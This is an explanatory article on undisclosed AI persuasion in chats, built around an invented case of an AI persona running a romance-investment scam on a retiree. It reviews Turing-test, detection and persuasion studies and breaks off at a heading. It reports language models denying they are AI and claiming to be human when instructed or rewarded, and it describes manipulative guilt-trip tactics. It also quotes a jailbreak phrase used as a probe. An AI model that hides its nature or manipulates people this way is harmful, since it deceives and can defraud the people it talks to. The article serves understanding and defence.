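# Undisclosed AI Persuasion and Manipulation in Private Messaging

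## What counts as undisclosed AI persuasion in a chat?

Undisclosed AI persuasion is the use of conversational software to change what a person thinks or does when that person doesn't know that the other party is a machine, doesn't know what it is there to achieve, or both. It takes place on messaging apps, dating sites, forums and email, where people are used to exchanging text with others they have never met. Swindlers, salespeople and canvassers wrote their own messages on these channels for years. They could hide their purpose, but someone who runs conversational software can also hide that the messages come from a machine.

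In an invented case, an AI system posing as a woman called Elena texts a retired teacher called Martin from an unknown number: "Hi Dr Lowe, Biscuit is still limping, should I bring him in tomorrow?" Martin replies that this isn't the vet. Elena apologises, thanks him for answering, gives her name and asks whether he has a dog himself, which he does. Three weeks later they write to each other every morning. Elena remembers the name of Martin's late wife, says she imports flowers, and has mentioned in passing once or twice that an uncle taught her to trade cryptocurrency.

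Scammers commonly open with a message that seems meant for someone else. *Relationship Investment Scams*, a notice on the US government's Investor.gov site, describes senders who count on the recipient replying out of politeness. Amy Nofziger of AARP, an American organisation for older people, says the sender then apologises and makes small talk.

Elena's messages come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces replies in everyday language. A language model on its own does nothing until someone sends it text. Elena wrote to Martin first, and writes again at seven each morning, because the operator has connected the model to a messaging account, a file of notes about Martin and a timer. This combination is an AI agent, meaning a language model with tools and memory that can act over time without a new prompt for every message. The *International AI Safety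 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that an agent pursues its goals "with little to no human oversight".

Elena is a persona, an invented character with a name and life story that the operator tells the model to play. People were carefully choosing personas before language models existed. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked inside scam compounds in Southeast Asia. One trafficking survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Most men would not ask many questions about that business, and her success made it seem that she didn't need their money.

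Martin's case is one of unsolicited contact, in which the agent or its operator starts the conversation. People who open a chatbot app know they are talking to an AI and have some idea why, but someone who receives a text has to work out who or what sent it and for what purpose, and usually sees no reason to try.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour by communication, honest or not. If Elena's messages accurately compare savings rates and urge Martin to leave an account that pays no interest, they are persuasion, even though the advice is decent. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reserves it for open appeals to a person's conscious deliberation, which makes manipulation a separate category. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed,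 Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats manipulation as a type of persuasion. The broader definition suits experiments better, because a researcher who sees that an opinion has changed often cannot tell which kind of influence changed it.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. The flower business is deception by lying, but deception doesn't require a lie. Suppose Martin asks whether he is talking to a real person and gets the reply, "Do I really type that fast?" The reply states nothing false, and he goes on believing what he believed before.

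Philosophers disagree about whether silence can deceive. Chisholm and Feehan thought that keeping someone from acquiring a true belief could count as deception. The usual reply is that this leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken. The dispute hardly matters for Elena, because her name, trade and uncle lead the recipient to believe that she is a real person. The persona therefore deceives on either view, even if no message denies that a machine wrote it. The dispute matters more when a reminder to vote comes from an unnamed number, because the recipient may never have formed any belief about who or what wrote it.

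Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Suppose Martin wants time to think about the investment. He hears nothing for a day, then receives the message "I thought you trusted me." The message gives him no reason to think the investment is sound. If it persuades him, it does so by exploiting his loneliness and his wish not to hurt someone.

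That is a working definition, and philosophers have not agreed on a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most of the candidates into accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offer the account that bears most directly on hidden persuasion, defining manipulation as hidden influence. If they are right, an agent that influences Martin in ways he could not easily notice manipulates him, even if its arguments are accurate. But people notice nagging and guilt trips, and most would still call both manipulative. One revised definition requires the intent to be hidden rather than the influence, so that the target feels the pressure but does not know what it is for. That still excludes a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the intent is obvious.

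Two papers led from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, show how much hangs on this. El-Sayed and colleagues define rationally persuasive output as output that convinces by relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, build on that work and add that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. Now imagine a chatbot that gives a user only true and relevant facts, all in the service of an aim its operator wants kept quiet. It passes the 2024 test and fails the 2026 one. Whether it therefore manipulates is arguable, since it need not exploit any bias or misstate anything. A good deal of undisclosed persuasion sits in exactly this spot, so it is safer to treat "the purpose was hidden" and "the methods were manipulative" as two separate findings. (Whether hiding is wrong in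 itself is a further question again.)

Intent is harder to establish when software does the persuading. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and considers whether a system can manipulate people even if its designers never meant it to. In Elena's case, the operator's intent resolves the question, but when an agent has a broad goal and wide freedom in how to pursue it, there may be no person who intended the manipulation.

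### Two things to hide

An operator can conceal a speaker's identity, its purpose, or both. Concealing identity means telling the person nothing, or something false, about whether the speaker is a machine. The operator conceals purpose when the person does not know what the speaker is trying to get them to believe or do.

| | Purpose disclosed | Purpose concealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity disclosed** | A weight-loss app offers a chatbot coach, and people sign up because they want it to push them. | A general-purpose chatbot works arguments against the user's own political view into everyday answers. |
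| **Identity concealed** | "Dana, a volunteer for the Harris Street campaign" texts to ask for a vote. Dana is a language model. | Elena befriends Martin on the way to his savings. |

People often want persuasion, as in the coach example, and El-Sayed and colleagues mention education and weight management as areas where they seek it. The chatbot with a hidden political aim comes from an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which gave people an AI assistant for ordinary use. For one group, the assistant had standing instructions to argue against each person's own position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. People in that group knew they were using a chatbot but didn't know it had been told to argue a side.

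Romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, belongs in Elena's cell. The scammer builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks, then steers the victim to a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues recreated the trust-building part, without the theft, by telling participants they would chat with two people, although one was an AI agent.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the model was instructed to get participants to sign a petition without revealing that it was trying to do so, but a participant who reads repeated messages praising a petition may guess the aim.

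The studies and laws in this field belong to different cells, and much confusion comes from applying conclusions about one cell to another. Identity disclosure is a notice that the speaker is an AI. A law that requires it moves a conversation from the bottom row to the top but leaves it in the same column. Martin would learn that Elena is software, but not what the friendship is meant to lead to. For that he would need intent disclosure, a notice of what the AI has been instructed to achieve and by what method. Similarly, an experiment in which everyone knows the speaker is a machine cannot show how people respond when they believe it is a person.

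### Who runs the agents

Fraudsters befriend people to get their money. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes fake friends who claim to be successful investors and direct people to bogus platforms. Sellers use AI sales agents on their own websites, according to Bengio and colleagues. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Researchers conceal identity or purpose because participants who knew might behave differently. Platforms run their own characters, including companions that simulate a personal relationship, and some developers tune these to keep people engaged. Some owners give an AI agent a broad goal and let it choose whom to write to and what to write, with little supervision.

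Sometimes parties other than the operator also have a purpose. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers among those who can shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives. In one of its examples, an agent nudges a person to stand up. The nudge serves the person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if the agent sends it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule. The wording can be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the chat.

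### How researchers measure an effect

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 residents of a town how far they agree, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a proposal to close the high street to cars. The average is 50. The researchers randomly assign 500 residents to a treatment group, which receives texts from an agent arguing for the closure, and 500 to a control group, which receives texts from the same agent about gardening. Afterwards the treatment group averages 54 and the control group 51, so the effect is 54 − 51 = 3 percentage points. Subtracting the control group's average removes the one-point rise that happened without the agent's arguments, perhaps because of a story in the local paper. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measures persuasion by the same subtraction.

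The studies use different control groups, so their effects measure different things. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chats with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. In the study by Velez and colleagues, it chats with the same assistant without the hidden instruction. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group reads information cards instead of chatting, and the cards also favour one side. Those experiments therefore measure only what conversation adds to slanted reading, which is narrower than its effect compared with no persuasive material.

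"Percentage points" has a second use that is easy to confuse with the first. Velez and colleagues also treat one of their questions as a hypothetical vote, counting support as a yes and every other answer as a no, and report the change in the share of yes votes. Average agreement could rise by 3 points because everyone agrees slightly more, with almost no votes changing, or because one resident in ten moves by 30 points.

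Many studies do not use a 0–100 scale. To compare them, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the town is 25 points, a 3-point effect is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 standard deviations. On a question where people nearly agree and the standard deviation is 10 points, the same 3-point effect is 0.3. The conversion lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, but the result also depends on how much people's answers varied.

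Now suppose that 200 of the 500 people in the treatment group blocked the number before reading any argument. The 3-point effect is an average over all 500, whether or not they read the texts, and is called the intention-to-treat effect. If the texts did nothing to the 200, the 300 who read them must have moved by an average of 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points. Comparing the 300 directly with the control group would be unfair, because people who don't block a strange number may be more patient, lonelier or more interested in town planning than those who do, and the control group contains both kinds. A campaign deciding whether to pay for the texts needs the 3-point figure, while someone worried about what the agent does to a person who keeps replying needs the 5-point figure.

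With 500 people in each group and a spread of 25, a simple comparison is uncertain by about 3 points either way (the 95% confidence interval), so we can't quite rule out that the texts in the imaginary study had no effect. Ten times as many people would cut the uncertainty to about 1 point, which is why researchers looking for small effects enrol thousands.

None of these figures shows how the agent got its result. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both how often a model uses manipulative cues, which they call propensity, and how far people's beliefs and behaviour shift, which they call efficacy. They call this efficacy "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" because some people may have changed their beliefs or behaviour for a good reason.

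## Can people tell that they are chatting with a machine?

People mostly can't tell when they are chatting with a well-instructed model in a short text conversation. The main evidence comes from the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a practical replacement for the question of whether machines can think. In its three-party form, a person called the interrogator exchanges messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human, and the interrogator then picks one. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably do better than that. Turing also mentioned five minutes of questioning and a 70% chance of a correct identification, but *Who are you?* (2026) traces these figures to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

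### Five minutes, then fifteen

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first circulated in 2025) ran this version with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The screen looked like an ordinary messaging app split down the middle. Interrogators wrote first, messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software briefly delayed the machine's replies, depending on the length of the messages. Games lasted up to five minutes, and the median game had eight messages.

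The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. The study included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to show that interrogators could spot a bad imitation.

| Win rate | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
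| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

When GPT-4.5 was told to act as a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators in both groups picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person, by a margin too large to be chance. Without that persona, the model was given only the rules of the game, some recent news and instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. Its win rate halved to 36%, which was not significantly higher than ELIZA's. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen interprets this to mean that the models can appear human but are less good at working out how to do so. That limitation offers Martin little protection,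 because whoever set up Elena has already worked it out for the model.

A machine can seem more human than a real person because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a real person may fit that idea badly. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human witnesses would have been judged human as often as the machine if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

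Because five minutes is short, the researchers repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and a compulsory fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, and interrogators still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or LLaMa. LLaMa, the only language model in both rounds, dropped from 65% to 56% among Prolific participants. A drop of that size could be due to chance, but the extra time might help interrogators a little.

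*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran the test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. They preregistered a prediction that judges would beat chance. In 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With a sample this small, judges could still have a modest ability to detect the model, but probably not a dependable one.

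As of the end of 2026, the evidence is that ordinary people do little better than guessing when they try to identify a well-instructed model from text alone, for at least the first 15 minutes of a conversation. The result might be different with conversations of an hour or more, expert participants, payment for correct answers, or practice with feedback, none of which Jones and Bergen tested.

### What people ask, and what gives a machine away

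Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions and experiences in half. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful. The latter may reveal little because language models have trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love.

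The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. When explaining their verdicts, people most often cited the flow of the conversation and its style, including typos and slang. The reasons people gave for correct verdicts were more specific, such as that a witness kept answering questions with questions or didn't know something that any AI would know. Some people judged the chatbot ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

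Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots did not consistently predict who would do well.

People seem to be much better at detecting a machine when they can ask it questions. *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* with 1,916 human judges. When they read finished conversations, judges recognised 66% of the human lines as human but only 47% of the machine lines as machine-made. In a small follow-up, judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and got all ten conversations right. Typing speed, message length and the model's stock refusals helped them. They began to make mistakes when the researchers switched to a Llama model without safety restrictions, so part of the advantage came from habits that an operator can remove. *Identity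 from the Outside* (2026) also cites work in which judges who could only read transcripts did worse than chance. If Martin's daughter scrolls through his messages from Elena, she is less able than he is to tell whether Elena is a machine, because he can ask Elena questions.

### Software as the judge

Chatbots are not clearly better than people at telling humans from AIs. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots attempting this identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. That count is low, but calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many AI participants there were, and judging the chatbots would also require knowing how many humans they mistook for AIs.

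Purpose-built classifiers do better. These programs learn from labelled examples which wording and sentence structures are typical of human or machine text. In the study that Antipov describes, fairly simple classifiers beat human judges on most tasks. hi-tech.ua's *AI can't fake toxicity* covers research on posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, in which classifiers recognised AI-written text with 70–80% accuracy, mainly by its overly friendly tone.

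That figure is not a reliable guide to private chat. Any worried dog owner could have typed Elena's first message, and at thirteen words it is too short to give a classifier much to count. A persona also changes the style that the classifier has learned to look for. Friendliness is a poor clue in a courtship because human suitors are friendly too.

Even a detector with 80% accuracy would flag more humans than bots if bots were rare. Suppose that 1,000 strangers write to users of an app, 50 of them are bots, and the detector is right about 80% of the bots and 80% of the people. It would flag 40 bots and 190 of the 950 people, so more than four in five flagged accounts would belong to humans.

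### Interrogators know to look

Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine. They could compare it with a real person, and their only task was to work out which was which. Martin has only one conversation, about a dog, and no particular reason to doubt that he is chatting with a person.

How strongly a clue should make someone suspect a machine depends on how likely they thought one was beforehand. If machines dodge a certain question three times as often as people do, a dodge raises the probability of a machine from 50% to 75% for an interrogator who begins with even odds. For a recipient who thinks that one in a hundred strangers is a bot, the same dodge raises the probability from 1% to only about 3%, so he reasonably carries on chatting.

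Laboratory tests can overstate how well people detect AI in private messages. Participants in a week-long WhatsApp experiment recognised the AI only in hindsight. But some differences favour recipients outside the laboratory, who may have weeks rather than minutes, can ask for a phone call, and have their own money at stake. The agent also has a harder job, because it has to canvass, sell or steer the conversation towards an investment while seeming human, and people have recognised an unlabelled campaign chatbot. It seems reasonable to treat laboratory detection rates as an upper limit for the first few messages from an unknown number. For a friendship that lasts a month, nobody has the comparison needed to show whether those rates are too high or too low.

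### People taken for bots

The interrogator in a three-party game must pick one of two chat partners as the machine, so whenever the machine wins, the format has forced the interrogator to call a real person a machine. Undergraduates did this to a fellow student in 69% of their games against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

A two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness who may be human or machine, gives a cleaner measure. In one such experiment, summarised in *Identity from the Outside*, interrogators judged real people to be human 67% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time. Speech makes people less likely to mistake humans for machines, but they still do. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used a spoken version of the test, listeners accepted real speakers as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

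These rates are probably too high for everyday life, where people aren't hunting for bots, but they show the downside of more suspicion. In the GPT-4 experiment, people said "human" only 13 percentage points more often to a human than to a machine, and the gap was the same for the readers in Antipov's account. If people this poor at telling the two apart became warier, they would catch more bots but also wrongly accuse nearly as many additional humans. In the university's release, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. That advice is sound, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone. The accusations presumably fall most often on people who spell carefully or avoid personal questions, as a cautious person might well do when writing to a stranger.

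### What a recipient can check

The simplest check is to ask. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 784 people from 49 countries write or speak what they would say next in a conversation if they wanted to find out whether they were talking to a machine. They asked directly in only 31% of their responses. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because the question may insult a match who is human.

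The researchers then asked the direct questions of 17 text models playing various roles, with no instruction about whether to admit to being an AI. The models disclosed it in 8% to 92% of replies, depending on the model. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did, so it can be worth asking again in different words. But the operator can defeat this check with one sentence. When the researchers told six text and speech models that were among the most likely to disclose never to say that they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, found that all eight flagship models tested would hide their identity when instructed to, and that seven claimed to be human without any instruction if the task rewarded it. For practical purposes, a user can therefore believe a chat partner that says it is an AI, but a denial is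 almost no evidence that the partner is human.

People naturally ask about family, work or feelings, but a model can easily answer such questions. Questions that require local knowledge are a slightly better test. The undergraduates, who could quiz each other about campus life, did better than the Prolific group, but most of them still mistook GPT-4.5 for a human. The researchers had given the model the current course offerings, and the operator of an agent can also supply local information or connect the agent to a search engine.

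Sending a nonsense message or a jailbreak has the best record of the text-only checks, though this may partly reflect the skill of the interrogators who used it. If the reply is a pancake recipe, Martin can conclude that he is chatting with a machine. An ordinary "what?" proves little, since a well-instructed model can also reply that way.

A phone call is more informative than any of these. In *Human or Machine?*, listeners judged no more than 38% of any speech system's responses to be human, far below the rate for real speakers. This advantage may not last, and it already looks smaller for cloned voices. *RealityTest* cites a study in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60% of the time. A video call also shows a face, but the experiments here do not measure how much that helps. An operation that employs people can have one of them take either kind of call.

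Martin can also check Elena's story. He can look up the flower business himself, ring it on a number that she did not supply, and ask for her. A fraudster who invented a company may have someone ready to answer, so a successful call doesn't prove that her story is true. But if the business has never heard of her, he has good reason to distrust her, whether or not she is a machine.

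## How persuasive are language models in conversation?

The best language models change opinions by text more than skilled people do, at least when both have a willing audience. Hackenburg and colleagues showed this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, comparing AI systems with human persuaders who included world-championship debaters and professional fundraisers. Most of the AI's lead seems to come from writing a lot very quickly, which an operator can't allow if the agent is to pass for a person. The useful figure for a case like Elena's is therefore how persuasive a model remains when it writes as little and as slowly as a person.

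### The contest

In the first three experiments, people recruited through Prolific rated their agreement with a position on UK policy on three 0–100 scales, chatted by text, then rated it again. Software randomly matched them with a person arguing for the position, an AI arguing for it, or an AI that kept to a non-political topic. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human, so these are experiments on concealed identity. They provide less evidence about concealed purpose, because it is fairly obvious that a stranger who defends one policy for that long is trying to persuade.

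Some of the human persuaders were ordinary Prolific users. Others had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, where their only feedback was whether they had reached the next round. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand and each held about five practice conversations with real participants. They could earn cash bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each for various causes. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week in advance and also competed for prizes.

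The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 percentage points compared with the neutral chat. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The canvassers' own effect was 6.9 points. For the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and read what it would have written at important moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and no other human group came closer. No individual persuader did better than the AI. Skill made little difference among the humans, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between persuaders in the same group.

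In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on information. Those conversations were about as persuasive as the ones built on information, so the choice of approach doesn't seem to explain why the humans lost.

The chat software put the humans at some disadvantage. They couldn't paste text, a rule meant to keep out AI-written arguments, and couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared answers would be faster, so the experiments may overstate AI's lead over people who work from scripts.

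Because people can change a questionnaire answer without giving anything up, the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, about three times as much. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated about 13p more. However, the canvassers had to type, whereas most canvassers work face to face, and participants could give away at most £1.

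Most of the effect wears off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. This fading matters little to a campaign that needs a vote on Thursday. An agent like Elena, which writes every morning, wouldn't have to rely on a single conversation, but these experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

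### Slowing the machine down

The second experiment also included a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before reply | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
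| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |

Delaying a reply is easy, but models follow length limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the target length every day so that the overall average would meet their goal. If the goal is 51 words and the first 40% of conversations averaged 60, the rest must average (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, so the next day's instructions set a target of 45.

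Under these limits, the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Coached debaters trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points, so they were about as persuasive as the restricted AI. Because length and speed changed together, the test can't show which mattered more.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the restricted AI was less persuasive because it conveyed less information. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Scores for the strength of the arguments and for how much participants had learned fell by almost 12 points with the restricted AI, while scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers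 could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

The fitted relationship between persuasion and the number of factual claims is logarithmic, so tripling the claims from 12 to 36 should add about as much persuasion as tripling them from 36 to 108. An agent whose messages are already dense with claims would need a great many more to gain a few more points.

It is less clear that the claims themselves persuade people, because the researchers reduced the number of claims only indirectly, by restricting length and speed. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular reader, or people might assume that a case with many arguments is strong. Participants don't seem to have been good at telling whether claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether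 participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

An AI posing as a person needs limits much like those on the restricted AI. Nobody types 294 words in under a second, and a text message that long looks odd even if it arrives slowly. Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one. Jones and Bergen's Turing test limited messages to 300 characters, or roughly 55 words, the same length at which the AI tied with coached debaters. A model can therefore probably keep its messages short enough to pass for human and still argue about as well as a prepared expert. However, the two experiments tested these abilities separately, and a chatty persona who fits a dozen policy facts into a conversation might arouse suspicion.

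Even without its lead over skilled humans, the agent keeps most of its effect. Subtracting that lead of 4.2 points from the unrestricted AI's effect of about 14 leaves nearly 10 points, or about 70%. The agent can also hold many conversations at once, writing to hundreds of other people during the 92 seconds it waits before replying to Martin. A human canvasser on £140 an hour who spends 14 minutes on each person costs about £33 per conversation, even with no time lost between conversations.

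An agent may argue more persuasively without a disguise, because an openly artificial agent can write at any length and labels have so far done little to make AI-written messages less persuasive. Operators presumably choose a disguise because people will answer Elena when they wouldn't answer a bot. How much persuasiveness the agent loses by posing as a human also depends on the channel. A 300-word email or forum post is unremarkable, so only the agent's speed would give it away. The experiment didn't combine long replies with a human delay, so we don't know how much of its lead an agent would keep if it wrote at length but replied at human speed.

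### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* examined what makes language models persuasive, using 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it wrote on the same kind of issue.

Bigger models are more persuasive, but only modestly, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Among commercial models, size did not predict persuasiveness well. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, though both are estimated to be the same size. The two versions differed in post-training, the further training that turns a program that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions.

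The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Having them imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had almost no effect. In a more effective method, the researchers trained another model to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download, but well under a point for commercial ones. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, where no developer can monitor its use or cut off the operator's access.

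Instructions also affect how persuasive a model is. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-regarded techniques did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and swaps personal experiences. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

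The extra facts were often wrong. Over all conversations, 81% of claims scored above 50 on a 100-point accuracy scale. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut that share from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself doesn't appear to persuade people, because telling a Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Perhaps models told to supply more facts run out of accurate ones and add inaccurate ones. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive choices would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate. An operator using an invented persona has much less reason to care about these inaccuracies than a campaign that signs its messages.

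In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status. They measured the change in the share of participants who took the chatbot's side, not in average agreement. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed that share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude also ranked first and Grok last in the combined results of an earlier round with mostly older models. In that round, the chatbots changed the share by an average of 20 points on the tuition question, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of up to a minute. Because a video can't respond to the viewer, this comparison doesn't show how the models would do against a live canvasser.

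When Chen and colleagues instructed models to argue from information, Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect rose from 17.4 points to 20.3, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. Without that instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to take actions such as calling their state representative. People's views shifted more in conversations with more of this urging, but not in conversations with more sources and figures. The direction of cause is uncertain, since a model may suggest a phone call because the person has already been persuaded.

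These results seem to conflict with the idea that more facts always help. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was on a five-point scale instead of counting claims. But the drop for GPT-5 is too large for that difference to explain. It seems safer to say that most models persuade better when they can say a lot, and that facts are often, though not always, the most persuasive thing to include.

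### Does it help to know the target?

A model can easily adapt its arguments to each person, and many people worry about this more than about its use of facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested three ways of personalizing arguments. In the simplest, the model saw the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. The other two used training data that also included details such as age, gender and political party. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and no method increased it by more than one point in any experiment.

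An earlier paper, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), suggested a larger effect. In the study, 900 Americans took part in short, structured debates against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent who lacked these details, GPT-4 with them raised the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate by 81%. Setting ties aside, this means GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

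One result can be statistically significant and another not, even if the two barely differ, so the two versions of GPT-4 need a direct comparison. The odds were 49% higher with personal details than without them (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49), with a confidence interval running from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The original article concluded that the details made the difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that a calculation error had made this comparison look significant. The correct P value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the details made no difference, is 0.07, not 0.04. The researchers also withdrew the statement that GPT-4 with personal details strongly outperformed GPT-4 without them.

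The British experiments had 85 times as many participants, so the small benefit they found is the better estimate for a single argument about politics. Elena, however, uses her file on Martin to make him like her, for example by remembering his late wife's name, and she has weeks to do it. None of these experiments tested that. Their persuaders and participants were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective between people who already have a relationship.

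### Why earlier comparisons were closer

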